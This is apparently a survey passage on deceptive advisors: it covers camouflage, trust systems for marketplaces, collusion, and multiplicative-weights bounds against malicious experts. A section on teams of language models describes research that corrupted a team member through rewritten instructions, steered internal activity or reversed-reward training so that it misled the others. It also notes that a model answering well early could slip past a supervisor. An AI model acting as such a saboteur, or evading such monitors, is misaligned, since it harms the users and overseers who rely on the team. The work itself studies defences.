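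In *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that such advisors are not very harmful. Some initial honesty can help an attacker against a user with hindsight, but never with a probability above one half. A trust system that can withstand camouflage may still fail against an advisor who lies less predictably.

This seems to contradict the game with decisions worth 1 and 10, where a well-trusted enemy always uses camouflage. The results differ because measuring in bits leaves out the stakes, so a truth on the small decision makes up for a lie on the big one, even though the lie matters ten times as much when measured in losses.

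The two approaches do agree when friends make up at most a quarter of advisors. The enemy's best strategy in the two-decision game is then the same one that Wang and colleagues derive for making two ratings worthless. The stakes don't affect this strategy because neither message is worth believing.

Camouflage does not hide information well from an agent that knows an advisor may use it, but it is a good way to win one important decision. Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment shows that it works even better against an agent that does not expect it.

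### Stake limits, delayed trust and unpredictable checks

The two-decision game can show how much some precautions reduce the agent's loss. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the advisor is a friend, and the two decisions have a total importance of 11. The table gives the agent's expected loss when both sides play their equilibrium strategies.

| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The agent ignores the advisor | 2.75 |
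| Big decision (10), then small (1) | 1.65 |
| Small decision (1), then big (10) | 1.60 |
| Two equal decisions (5.5 each) | 1.17 |
| The agent knows from the start who is an enemy | 0.55 |

Putting the small decision first hardly helps, because the enemy waits for the large one before lying. Splitting the total stakes evenly between the two decisions reduces the loss by more than a quarter, because the enemy now usually lies on the first and the agent finds it out before the second. This clearly justifies limiting how much can depend on any single piece of advice, but only if the agent can divide its big decisions and learns the result of each part before making the next. Many decisions, such as whether to land an aircraft, can't be divided.

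Another approach is to limit what the advisor can gain. Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed when honesty is hard to verify. Such restrictions could deter an advisor who lies for profit, but would not stop one who simply wants the agent to fail.

Delaying trust works if an enemy has to give something up to stay honest during the probation period. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, the equilibrium probability that the advisor is a machine rises from 20% to 65% after four true reports, because an enemy would have passed up a lie of some value each time. If those four decisions had been trivial, the same record could have raised the probability only to about 50%, because above that level every enemy would prefer to wait, and a clean record would stop being evidence. An agent that tests its advisor on trivial questions therefore learns little about how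 the advisor will behave on an important one.

Probation also requires preventing the advisor from starting again under a new name. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* uses the term "whitewashing" for when a buyer with a bad record opens a new account and gets back the default level of trust (0.5 in the models it examined). Giving newcomers less trust reduces what a malicious advisor gains from whitewashing, but honest newcomers then have to wait longer to be useful.

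The agent can also make it harder for an enemy to choose when to deceive. If the advisor in the two-decision game never learns which decision is more important, each has an expected importance of 5.5, and the enemy behaves as it would with two equal decisions. The agent cuts its expected loss from 1.60 to 1.17 without having to divide anything.

Surprise checks have a similar effect. Suppose the agent verifies the advisor's message before acting on a random half of its big decisions. The enemy still waits, but the checks halve the agent's expected loss to 0.80. Checking only the small decision would achieve nothing, since a waiting enemy tells the truth there anyway. These precautions work only if the advisor cannot see the stakes or predict the checks, but an advisor often gets its role because it can see more than the agent.

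## Weighing several advisors when some are malicious

An agent with one advisor can check a report only against its own experience. Having several advisors also lets it compare their reports, which may expose a lie told by only one of them. But malicious advisors can back up each other's lies, and an agent that relies on agreement may then reject the honest reports.

Much of the research on this problem concerns online marketplaces. The agent is a buyer who wants to know whether a seller will deliver, and the advisors are other buyers who report on their own dealings with that seller. Software called a trust system combines these reports. Some trust systems filter out reports that disagree with the majority, while others weight each advisor's reports by how accurate that advisor has been.

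### Counting successes and failures

Many trust systems start from the same arithmetic. If a seller has delivered $m$ times and failed $n$ times, the estimated probability that it will deliver next time is

$$\frac{m+1}{m+n+2}$$

This is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible delivery rate is. Its parameters are $\alpha = m+1$ and $\beta = n+1$. Before any dealings, the curve is flat and the estimate is 0.5. Nine deliveries out of ten give an estimate of 0.83. Ninety out of a hundred give 0.89 and a much narrower curve, because there is more evidence.

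An agent that hardly knows a seller can add other buyers' counts of successes and failures to its own. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, note that if the advisors are honest and the seller treats all buyers alike, the result is the same as if the agent had seen all those dealings itself. A liar can distort the result by inventing a long record. In one of their examples, about 540 successes and 280 failures give an estimated success rate of 0.66, but adding a report of about 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures lowers it to 0.51.

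### Filtering by majority

*Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* describes a filter that Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added to the Beta Reputation System in 2004 to remove advisors who disagree with the rest. The system first calculates the seller's reputation from everyone's reports. It then draws a beta curve for each advisor and drops the advisor if the overall reputation falls in the extreme tail of that curve. It recalculates the reputation from the remaining advisors and repeats the test until nobody else drops out.

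Suppose ten advisors have each dealt ten times with a seller who delivers 90% of the time. Seven honestly report nine successes and one failure, and three liars report one success and nine failures. The seller's overall reputation is then 0.66. If the filter cuts off 1% at each end of each advisor's curve, 0.66 falls well within the part cut off for the liars, but not for the honest advisors. The filter therefore removes the liars' reports, and the reputation rises to 0.89.

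With seven liars and three honest advisors, the same steps remove the honest ones and the reputation ends at 0.11. The filter cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only which reports are in the majority.

### Weighting advisors by their record

TRAVOS judges each advisor by the outcomes that followed its earlier reports. It divides the possible estimates into five bands (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on). When an advisor's report about a seller falls in the top band, the agent looks up its own dealings with sellers that this advisor had previously placed in the top band. It draws a beta curve from those results, and the share of the area under the curve inside the top band is the advisor's estimated accuracy, $\rho$.

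The agent then weakens the report. It moves the report's mean and standard deviation towards those of the flat curve, which represents knowing nothing:

$$\bar{E} = 0.5 + \rho\,(E - 0.5), \qquad \bar{s} = 0.289 + \rho\,(s - 0.289)$$

Here $E$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reported curve, and 0.289 is the standard deviation of the flat curve. Finally, the agent finds the counts of successes and failures that would produce the weakened curve and adds them to its total.

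For example, an advisor reports that a seller delivered 45 times out of 50, so $E$ is 0.88 and $s$ is 0.044. The table shows how much this report counts, depending on how earlier sellers in the advisor's top band performed.

| Agent's dealings with those sellers | Estimated accuracy ρ | Successes counted | Failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 successes, 1 failure | 0.68 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
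| 4 successes, 6 failures | 0.002 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Even if the advisor has a good record, the fifty dealings it reports count as only about nine. If it is a newcomer, they count as little more than one. A liar therefore no longer gains much by inventing a huge number of dealings.

Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with the majority filter in a simulated market with 101 sellers and 20 advisors. Noisy advisors added random errors to their reports, while lying advisors reported one minus the true estimate. With liars present, TRAVOS estimated the sellers' reliability at least as well as the filter, and it improved as the agent gained experience with the advisors. When half the advisors lied, both systems did better than an agent that rated every seller 0.5. When all of them lied, both did worse than that agent, though TRAVOS made smaller errors than the filter.

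The filter slightly outperformed TRAVOS when every advisor was noisy and the agent had seen fewer than ten results per advisor. Teacy and colleagues suggest that the random errors averaged out to zero, so removing outliers was enough. The liars were deliberate but predictable, so an agent that recognised them could have reversed their reports, but TRAVOS only learns to ignore them.

### What breaks each method

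*Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* tested both systems in a simulated market with 20 buyers, who also acted as advisors. A large dishonest seller competed with a large honest one, and the malicious buyers gave unfair ratings to help the dishonest seller. A score of 1 means the honest buyers always chose the honest seller, and −1 means they always chose the dishonest one. For the last column, the agent removed every advisor whose TRAVOS trust was below 0.5, then applied the majority filter to the rest.

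| Malicious buyers | Majority filter | TRAVOS | TRAVOS, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20, always unfair | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 6 of 20, new account every day | −0.48 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 14 of 20, always unfair | −0.98 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 14 of 20, fair at first | −0.63 | −0.60 | −0.57 |
| 14 of 20, new account every day | −0.60 | −1.00 | 0.98 |

The majority filter failed even against a minority when the attackers kept changing accounts, because it was strictest with the most experienced advisors. An honest buyer with a long record has a narrow curve, so even a small difference from the overall reputation can put that reputation in the curve's tail. An account with a single rating has a wide curve and nearly always passes.

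TRAVOS had trouble with a dishonest majority mainly at the start, when it had little evidence about any advisor. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.6 to each of 6 honest advisors and 0.4 to each of 14 liars, and each advisor submits one rating. In a simplified version of the calculation, the honest seller's reputation is 0.41 and the dishonest seller's is 0.59. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest seller's reputation would be 0.73 and the dishonest seller's 0.27. TRAVOS moves towards such weights as results come in, but attackers who change accounts every day never build up the record it needs to adjust their weights.

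Combining the methods worked against new accounts because TRAVOS had placed those accounts just below the 0.5 threshold. The combination failed against attackers who were fair at first, because they ended up just above the threshold. Two other combinations that used a different weighting method withstood every attack in the study, scoring at least 0.87. However, the attackers followed fixed scripts and did not adapt to the defence they faced.

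*Combining Direct Trust and Indirect Trust in Multi-Agent Systems* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues, 2020) compared random and planned dishonesty more directly. A buyer with ten sellers and ten advisors traded until it had 500 successful deals. When it used only its own experience, its failure rate was 23.2%. With TRAVOS, the rate fell to 18.6% when eight advisors gave random ratings. It rose to 31.0% when eight advisors were honest about bad sellers but gave the lowest possible rating to any seller they had found at least 50% reliable.

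The selective liars told many truths but hid the sellers the buyer most needed to find. A buyer that avoids slandered sellers also gets few chances to discover that the ratings were false, which probably helped the lie last. With six selective liars instead of eight, TRAVOS still did better than the buyer's own experience, at 17.5%.

A buyer's own experience was most useful when advisors changed their behaviour over time. The best general rule Parhizkar and colleagues found was to reduce the weight on advice about a seller exponentially with the number of times the buyer had dealt with that seller. Advice kept 37% of its original weight after ten dealings and 5% after thirty.

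### Why surprise is a poor reason to ignore a report

The majority filter is an example of endogenous discounting, which gives a report less weight because it conflicts with other reports or with the agent's own experience. Exogenous discounting relies on separate evidence about the source, such as its past accuracy. *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations* (Muller, Liu and Zhang, 2015) argues that endogenous discounting is a mistake because it makes an agent reject evidence for not fitting what it already believes.

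They prove this for a broad class of trust systems, described by a "meta-model". Each seller and advisor has a strategy, a rule that turns what it can observe into probabilities for what it will do. An advisor's strategy may involve lying or treating some sellers differently from others. The basic version leaves out strategies that depend on past behaviour, such as being honest ten times and then cheating, but Muller and colleagues say the result also holds for an extended version that includes them. The main assumption is that the strategies are independent, so advisors do not collude outside the system.

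Write $f$ for the seller's strategy, $r_1, \dots, r_k$ for reports about that seller from $k$ advisors, and $e$ for what the agent has learned from other sellers, which tells it how far to trust each advisor. The theorem then amounts to

$$P(f \mid r_1, \dots, r_k, e) \;\propto\; P(f) \prod_{j=1}^{k} P(r_j \mid f, e)$$

The agent can therefore evaluate each report separately and multiply the results. Because each evaluation ignores the other reports and the product includes every result, the agent never needs to discount a report for disagreeing with the others to reach the correct answer.

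Muller and colleagues use a simulation to show how the mistake causes harm. A seller's quality falls into one of ten equal bands. Each advisor names the right band with probability 0.5 and otherwise names one of the nine wrong bands at random. The endogenously discounting agent rejects any report that names a band to which it currently gives a probability of 5% or less.

Once in 36 runs, the first two advisors name the same wrong band. The agent is now 90% sure of that band and gives each of the others about 1%. From then on it rejects every report that names the true band, while accepting any that repeat the error. An agent without this rule would count the correct reports:

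| Correct reports after the false start | Belief in the wrong band | Belief in the true band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% |
| 1 | 83% | 9% |
| 2 | 48% | 48% |
| 3 | 10% | 89% |

The order of the evidence can also change the result. In another of their simulations, an agent that had heard two very low ratings rejected a high one. When the agent instead began with a good experience of its own and a middling rating, it rejected the two low ratings and accepted the high one.

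Over 10,000 simulated choices about whether to deal with a seller, the discounting agent rejected correct reports in 15% to 20% of cases. It earned somewhat less than the agent that kept them, but much more than one that ignored all advice. Muller and colleagues accept that a rough trust system may do better with such a filter than without one, but they want designers to show that no other method would work better.

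#### Joint inference

A surprising report is more likely to be a lie, which is consistent with the theorem. In the table, the first correct report reduces the agent's belief in the wrong band only from 90% to 83%. The same calculation lowers its trust in that advisor from 50% to 9%, since the advisor was reliable only if the true band was the one it named. The 83% already reflects the conflict between the report and the agent's earlier belief, so if the agent then used the 9% as a new weight for the same report, it would count that conflict twice.

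An agent that keeps a joint belief about the state and each advisor's honesty therefore avoids the fallacy. It may give little credence to a surprising report, but it does not rule the report out, so further reports can raise that credence. The agent that became 69% sure its advisor was lying reasoned this way. Merdes and colleagues' worry about confirmation bias applies less to such an agent than to a filter, because the agent can reverse its doubts.

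However, the accuracy of joint inference depends on its model. Asmar and Kochenderfer's 2025 method has no advisor type for liars, so it can still rate a liar as reliable.

Researchers also disagree about which systems commit the fallacy. Muller and colleagues list TRAVOS among those that do, while Teacy and colleagues call their method exogenous. The 2006 description supports Teacy and colleagues, because TRAVOS weights a new report by how earlier reports turned out, not by how well it fits the agent's current opinion.

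#### Collusion

If advisors collude, their strategies are no longer independent and the theorem fails. By a weaker result, the agent can still separate its own observations from the reports, so it remains a mistake to reject a report because it conflicts with personal experience. Muller and colleagues have no proof about comparing the reports with each other, but they argue that simple comparisons help a coalition, since its members can all say the same thing to gain weight. They recommend using clustering methods to look for coalitions.

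A small calculation shows why agreement among advisors is hard to interpret. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. There is a 90% chance that the advisors are independent and each right 80% of the time, and a 10% chance that they all belong to a coalition that gives the wrong answer. The advisors then all give the same answer.

| Advisors who all agree | Chance they are right, if collusion is impossible | Chance they are right, with a 10% risk of collusion |
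|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5% | 81% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.999% | 49% |

Ten independent advisors with this accuracy would all be right only about 11% of the time, so complete agreement is a sign of collusion. Here the agent does have to compare the reports, which it does by including the coalition in its model. Discarding advisors who disagree would make the agent more vulnerable.

### The attack that leaves the least information

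Both the marketplace tests and the collusion example assume a particular way of lying. Wang, Muller and colleagues, in *Information Theoretical Analysis of Unfair Rating Attacks under Subjectivity*, instead look for the most harmful rating strategy available. They measure harm as in the group's study of camouflage, by the information that a rating $R$ still gives the agent about the fact $O$ that the advisor observed:

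$$I(O;R) = H(O) - H(O \mid R)$$

$H(O)$ is the agent's uncertainty, in bits, before it sees the rating, and $H(O \mid R)$ is its average uncertainty afterwards. Unless honest advisors are rare, attackers do best by spreading their lies evenly over the false answers, as in the group's earlier work.

With $n$ equally likely answers and a probability $p$ of at least $1/n$ that the advisor is honest, the worst attack leaves

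$$\log_2 n + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{n-1}$$

bits. An honest rating with three possible answers carries 1.58 bits. If the advisor is honest with probability 0.8, the worst attack leaves 0.66 bits, and at 0.5 it leaves only 0.085.

The measure sets an upper limit on how well any trust system can do, but a real system may fall well short of it. In their earlier simulations, Wang and colleagues gave TRAVOS and two other systems the correct value of $p$, which specifies how many advisors are dishonest but not how they will lie. All three systems still judged sellers poorly under the worst attacks.

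#### Differences of taste

Honest advisors may also disagree because they want different things. A guest who cares about cleanliness may praise a hotel that another would reject for its location. Wang and colleagues describe this with a table of probabilities for what an honest advisor will say, given what the agent would have thought. In one of their examples there are three possible opinions and three ratings:

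| The agent would think | Honest advisor says A | Says B | Says C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 25% | 5% | 70% |

To hide the truth completely, attackers must make every rating equally likely whatever the agent would have thought. They do this by adding false ratings wherever honest advisors leave a gap. This is possible when

$$p \le \frac{1}{\sum_r \max_o P(r \mid o, \text{honest})}$$

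The sum of the largest entries in each column of the table is 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.8, so attackers can make the ratings worthless even if 55.6% of advisors are honest. If honest advisors always agreed with the agent, the sum would be 3 and the limit would be 33.3%. With only slight differences of taste, Wang and colleagues get a limit of 34.6%.

At $p = 0.5$, for example, the attackers can make the agent hear A 45% of the time, B 20% and C 35%, whatever the truth is. Differences of taste hide the attackers, much as honest mistakes hid the market insiders in Benabou and Laroque's model. Wang and colleagues also prove that, among advisors they can rank by subjectivity, the more subjective ones always allow an attack at least as harmful as the less subjective ones do.

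Asking for separate ratings of features such as cleanliness and location is a common remedy, but it does not reliably help and can make attacks easier, because people may also have different standards for each feature. Grouping advisors by past behaviour works better. Knowing an advisor's group never reduces the information the agent can expect from a rating, and usually increases it. The agent can safely ignore a group only if the group's ratings carry no information, so a group in which most members are dishonest may still be useful.

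### Teams of language models

Language models that work together also act on each other's messages, and some of those models may come from developers the user has no reason to trust. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) divides the models in such a team into reliable, faulty and adversarial. In computer science, a "Byzantine" component is one that may behave in any way. Experiments do not always separate the three groups clearly.

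Zhou and colleagues found that teams became more resilient when they had more members and more links between them. The faulty members in their study gave random answers, so the finding may not hold for a liar, who can use the same links to reach more of the team.

#### Faults that someone wrote on purpose

In *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) corrupted one member of a team at a time without telling the others. They tested six existing systems on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text quality, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

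They made faulty members in two ways. AutoTransform uses a language model to study a member's instructions, list ways to introduce errors that the other members would not notice, and rewrite the instructions accordingly. AutoInject leaves the member unchanged but intercepts its messages, picks a set share of them at random, and replaces some of their lines or sentences with wrong ones. AutoTransform's errors are therefore meant to mislead, whereas AutoInject's are written deliberately but occur at random, like the unreliable guidance studied by Dallot and colleagues.

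The systems had three structures. In a linear team, each member passes its work to the next. In a flat team, members talk to each other as equals. A hierarchical team adds a leader who receives the work of several members and can compare it. The final version of the study appeared in 2025, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in such teams, lists it under a new title that refers to "faulty" instead of "malicious" agents. In that version, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures, according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). The 2024 version also ranked hierarchical teams first, and it put linear teams last. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the leader, who sees several versions of the same work, and to the lack of a return path in a linear chain.

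In the 2024 experiments, AutoInject did more damage than AutoTransform. This does not mean that random faults are worse than malicious ones, because the models with rewritten instructions carried out their malicious role poorly. They often lost track of their harmful task as the conversation went on and corrected their errors when other members asked them to, and they sometimes failed to come up with a subtle enough error.

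Injected errors improved some results. An obvious mistake could prompt the team to recheck the code and fix other faults already in it. In debates, a wrong answer could break up a repetitive discussion. A competent attacker would avoid mistakes that invite checking. Spreading errors over more messages hurt performance more than putting more errors into each message.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The Challenger is an added instruction for every member to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra member that reviews messages and corrects them before they reach the others. In the final version, these recovered, in the best case, 96.4% of the errors that faulty members made. Because the Inspector can rewrite everyone's messages, it helps only if it is honest.

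#### Malicious models in four kinds of collaboration

In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) made the harmful members more consistently harmful. They took a team of five specialised versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and added a sixth, corrupted in one of four ways. They gave it hostile instructions, shifted its internal activity in a malicious direction, trained it on wrong and unsafe answers, or used reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers more highly. These faults were deliberate but not tailored to the team the model was joining.

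Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of collaboration between models, with two methods of each kind, on ten sets of questions. In the first kind, a router picks one model to answer each question. In the second, the models exchange written answers and comments. In the third, they combine their scores for the next word. In the fourth, developers merge the models' weights into a single model. The table gives the largest average loss for seven of the eight methods.

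| Collaboration method | Largest average loss |
|---|---|
| Router based on a graph network | 34.99% |
| Router based on a language model | 21.72% |
| Merging weights after trimming them | 8.10% |
| Written feedback | 7.08% |
| Written debate | 4.79% |
| Averaging next-word scores | None |
| Merging only models that improve the result | None |

Routing methods lost the most performance because a router that picks the malicious model gives it complete control of the answer. With averaging, one model in six has only a small influence on each word. Combining scores does not always protect a team, however. The eighth method contrasts the strongest model's scores with the weakest's, and its performance on school mathematics problems fell from 0.565 to 0.220 after one of the corrupted models joined.

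The average loss across methods and attacks was 7.12% on reasoning and 7.94% on safety. Some scores rose when the malicious model joined. In the written debates, for example, the score on school mathematics rose from 0.653 to 0.726 with the model trained on reversed rewards. These averages can therefore understate the damage an attack does on the tasks where it works.

For routers and written exchanges, Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the malicious model. In one approach, the models voted on which member looked suspicious, or the router sometimes used its second choice. In the other, an outside supervisor scored each model's first answer and disabled the lowest scorers. The supervisor was either an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or a reward model, which is trained to rate answers. The table shows results for the language-model router when the sixth model's internal activity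 had been shifted.

| Task | Without attack | Attacked | No supervisor | Qwen as supervisor | Reward model as supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining unsuitable requests | 0.568 | 0.410 | 0.424 | 0.569 | 0.549 |
| School mathematics | 0.576 | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.607 | 0.589 |
| Programming | 0.893 | 0.836 | 0.721 | 0.843 | 0.821 |

Supervisors restored most of the lost performance on the first two tasks but little or none on programming. Without a supervisor, the defence reduced programming performance more than the attack had, perhaps because the router's second choice was often worse at programming.

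Supervisors restored performance to an average of about 95% of its original level according to the paper's abstract, or 96.8% according to its introduction. These are percentages of the original performance, not of the performance lost. A team that had lost 7% would already be at 93% without any defence, so the figures sound better than they are. For the same reason, they are not comparable with Huang and colleagues' 96.4%.

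The supervisor scores answers before the models start to work together, so a model that answered well at that stage and misled the others later would probably pass. A team could instead weight each member by its long-term record, as TRAVOS does, but it would then be vulnerable to models that behave well until the others trust them. The malicious models were also easier to catch because they gave bad answers from the start and were no more capable than the Qwen model that judged them.

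## Limiting the damage by checking advice against results

An agent that sees the results of its decisions can ignore its advisors' motives and rely more on whatever advice has worked. Researchers in several fields have proved limits on how much such an agent can lose, whether bad advice is malicious or an honest mistake.

### Keeping score with multiplicative weights

Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, explain the best-known method using the example of predicting a share price. Each morning, the agent hears from a panel of experts, who may know nothing or may be working together. It then predicts whether the price will rise or fall that day, and loses a dollar if it is wrong. Following the majority can fail, because most of the experts could be wrong every day. Instead, the agent starts by giving every expert a weight of 1, and each day it makes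 the prediction with more total weight behind it. After the market closes, the agent multiplies the weight of each expert who was wrong by a fixed factor, such as one half.

Suppose nine of ten experts always lie and the tenth is always right. The liars' combined weight starts at 9 and halves each day, to 4.5, 2.25, 1.125 and 0.56, so from the fifth day the honest expert outweighs them. Liars who took turns lying would not gain much. Whenever the agent is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, and halving that weight removes at least a quarter of the total. The total starts at 10 and cannot fall below 1, the honest expert's weight, so the agent makes at most eight mistakes. The majority filter for online sellers failed against seven liars in ten because it compared reports with each other and never with outcomes.

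If the best expert is sometimes wrong too, this version can make about twice as many mistakes as that expert. The agent avoids the doubling by choosing one expert at random each day, with probability proportional to weight. In the usual form of the rule, the agent multiplies each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss from that expert's advice on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger learning rate $\eta$ reduces the weight more for the same loss.

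The agent's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. A theorem from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates, limits the expected regret with $N$ experts and $T$ rounds to

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{T\eta}{8}$$

With a small $\eta$ the agent is slow to drop bad experts, and with a large one it overreacts to single mistakes. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives

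$$\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, the agent should expect to lose at most about 34 units more than the best expert, however the other nine lie. Adding 990 more liars raises this limit to only 59. If the agent does not know how long the game will last, it can lower $\eta$ as it goes. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves a limit of $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ for this case, or about 48 units in the ten-expert example.

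The agent can also treat its own judgement as an eleventh expert. It should then lose at most about 35 units more than if it had ignored all advice. For yes-or-no questions, it can pair each real expert with an imaginary one who always gives the opposite answer. This raises the limit to about 39 units but lets the agent benefit from a consistent liar.

The guarantee is only relative to the best expert, so the agent can still do badly if every expert is bad, including its own judgement. The agent must also learn how much loss each expert's advice would have caused in every round, including the advice it did not take.

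The limit also scales with the largest possible loss on a single decision. In the earlier example of ten decisions, where one mistake could lose 50 points and the other nine 1 point each, an agent choosing between the advisor and its own judgement gets a limit of about 93 points. The agent can lose at most 59 points in total, so the theorem gives no protection against an advisor that saves its lie for the decision with the most at stake.

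### Experts who lie on purpose

*Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies how this method performs against the all-knowing malicious expert described earlier. The agent takes a weighted average of yes-or-no predictions from that expert and from an honest expert, who is right with probability $\mu$. Its loss is the share of weight on the wrong answer.

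Etesami and colleagues proved that always lying is close to the most damaging strategy for a malicious expert that must fix its whole plan in advance. Against a constant liar, an agent that halves an expert's weight after each mistake loses only about 1.3 units more in total than the honest expert, however long the game lasts.

A malicious expert does more harm if it can react to events, as Bayraktar and two co-authors showed with a simple strategy. Suppose $\mu = 0.8$, the experts start with equal weights, and the agent again halves the weight of an expert that was wrong. The malicious expert lies while it holds half the total weight. When a lie cuts its share to a third, it tells the truth until a mistake by the honest expert brings its share back to half. Then it starts lying again.

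In the long run this expert is right 80% of the time, as often as the honest one. But it lies when it has the most influence, so the agent loses about 0.227 per round instead of 0.2, or about 2,700 extra units over 100,000 rounds. Other strategies may do more harm, but none can raise the agent's long-run average loss above $1-\mu^2$, which is 0.36 here.

This result is consistent with the regret theorem. Halving corresponds to $\eta \approx 0.69$, and when $\eta$ stays fixed, the second term of the theorem's limit grows in proportion to $T$. If the agent lowers $\eta$ over time, the malicious expert's extra damage per round shrinks to zero. The bound Bayraktar used to prove this allows at most about 373 extra units over 100,000 rounds. A harsh fixed penalty also lets the malicious expert regain its influence after a single honest mistake, though it may look safer.

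Regret is also a problematic measure when advisors react to the agent. It compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost by following one advisor, assuming all the advice would have stayed the same. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) argues that this comparison loses much of its meaning against an adversary that adapts. For example, an advisor that uses camouflage might have lied sooner if the agent had trusted it from the start.

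The paper instead uses policy regret, which compares the agent with the best fixed course of action, including the reactions that course would have provoked. For agents that see only the results of their own choices, no algorithm can guarantee that average policy regret will shrink to zero against every adversary, but such a guarantee is possible if the adversary remembers only a limited number of recent rounds. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) similarly assumes that the opponent responds only to the agent's last $m$ policies. Neither guarantee covers an advisor that remembers the whole relationship.

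Self-interested experts are easier to handle if they want influence. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, 2025) describes a way of selecting forecasts under which experts maximise their perceived chance of future selection by reporting what they believe. This removes a reason to exaggerate, but it would not deter a malicious expert who is willing to give up influence for one damaging lie. With $N$ experts over $T$ rounds, the regret grows as $\sqrt{TN}$, so each extra expert adds more to it than under multiplicative weights.

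### Limiting the loss from a false prediction

Scoring advice against results takes many rounds. For a single problem, the agent can instead limit in advance how much it could lose by following a bad prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a banker who advises a customer to invest a whole account in one company's shares. A prudent customer might take the advice seriously but would not risk everything on it.

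In the earlier ski-rental problem, renting costs 1 a day and buying costs $b$. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a revised version of a 2018 paper) adds a trust parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with lower values meaning more trust. An advisor predicts the number of skiing days. If the prediction is at least $b$, the skier buys on day $\theta b$. Otherwise the skier rents at first and buys on day $b/\theta$ if the season is still going. Both days are rounded up.

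Suppose the skis cost 100 and $\theta = 0.5$. If the advisor correctly predicts a long season, the skier rents for 49 days and buys on day 50, paying 149 when the lowest possible cost was 100. If the prediction was a lie and the season ends on day 50, the skier has still paid 149, but renting throughout would have cost only 50. The opposite lie, predicting a short season when it is long, makes the skier rent for 199 days and then buy, for a total of 299 instead of 100. Either lie makes the skier pay almost three times the lowest possible cost.

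The skier pays at most $1+\theta$ times the lowest possible cost when the advice is right and at most $1+1/\theta$ times that cost when it is wrong.

| θ | Correct advice | False advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Setting $\theta = 1$ gives the same guarantee as having no advisor. Kumar and colleagues also proved that small prediction errors do limited harm. For example, if $\theta = 0.5$ and the lowest possible cost is 100, a prediction that is wrong by 10 days leads to a cost of at most 1.7 times the lowest possible.

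According to *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), Wei and Zhang later proved that these ratios are subject to the same strict trade-off as those of Angelopoulos and colleagues, whose rules do very slightly better, though the advantage shrinks as the skis become more expensive.

Drawing the purchase day at random from a suitable distribution improves both ratios. For skis that cost 100, $\theta = 0.5$ then gives about 1.27 with correct advice and 2.61 with false advice. These ratios are averages over the draw and assume that the adversary cannot see which day the skier drew.

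How much the agent must give up for protection depends on the problem. In bin packing, an algorithm puts items into bins as they arrive, and the goal is a low ratio of bins used to the fewest possible. A method by Angelopoulos and colleagues guarantees a ratio of 1.5 with correct advice and 6 with malicious advice. If the designer accepts 1.55 with correct advice, the ratio with malicious advice falls to 5.1, and accepting 1.7 lowers it to 2.4.

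### When the other side reacts

An opponent in a game reacts to what the agent does, unlike a ski season. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that repeatedly plays a game against an opponent who is also learning. The opponent uses a "no-regret" method, which means that its average regret shrinks towards zero. The agent receives a possibly wrong prediction of the opponent's payoffs. If the prediction is right, the agent can work out its Stackelberg strategy, the best mix of actions to commit to when the opponent will adapt to it.

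In one example, the agent has a safe action that always earns 0 and a risky one that earns 1 if the opponent cooperates and loses 10 otherwise. The opponent's best response is to cooperate as long as the agent plays safe at least two-thirds of the time. The agent should therefore take the risk in one round out of three.

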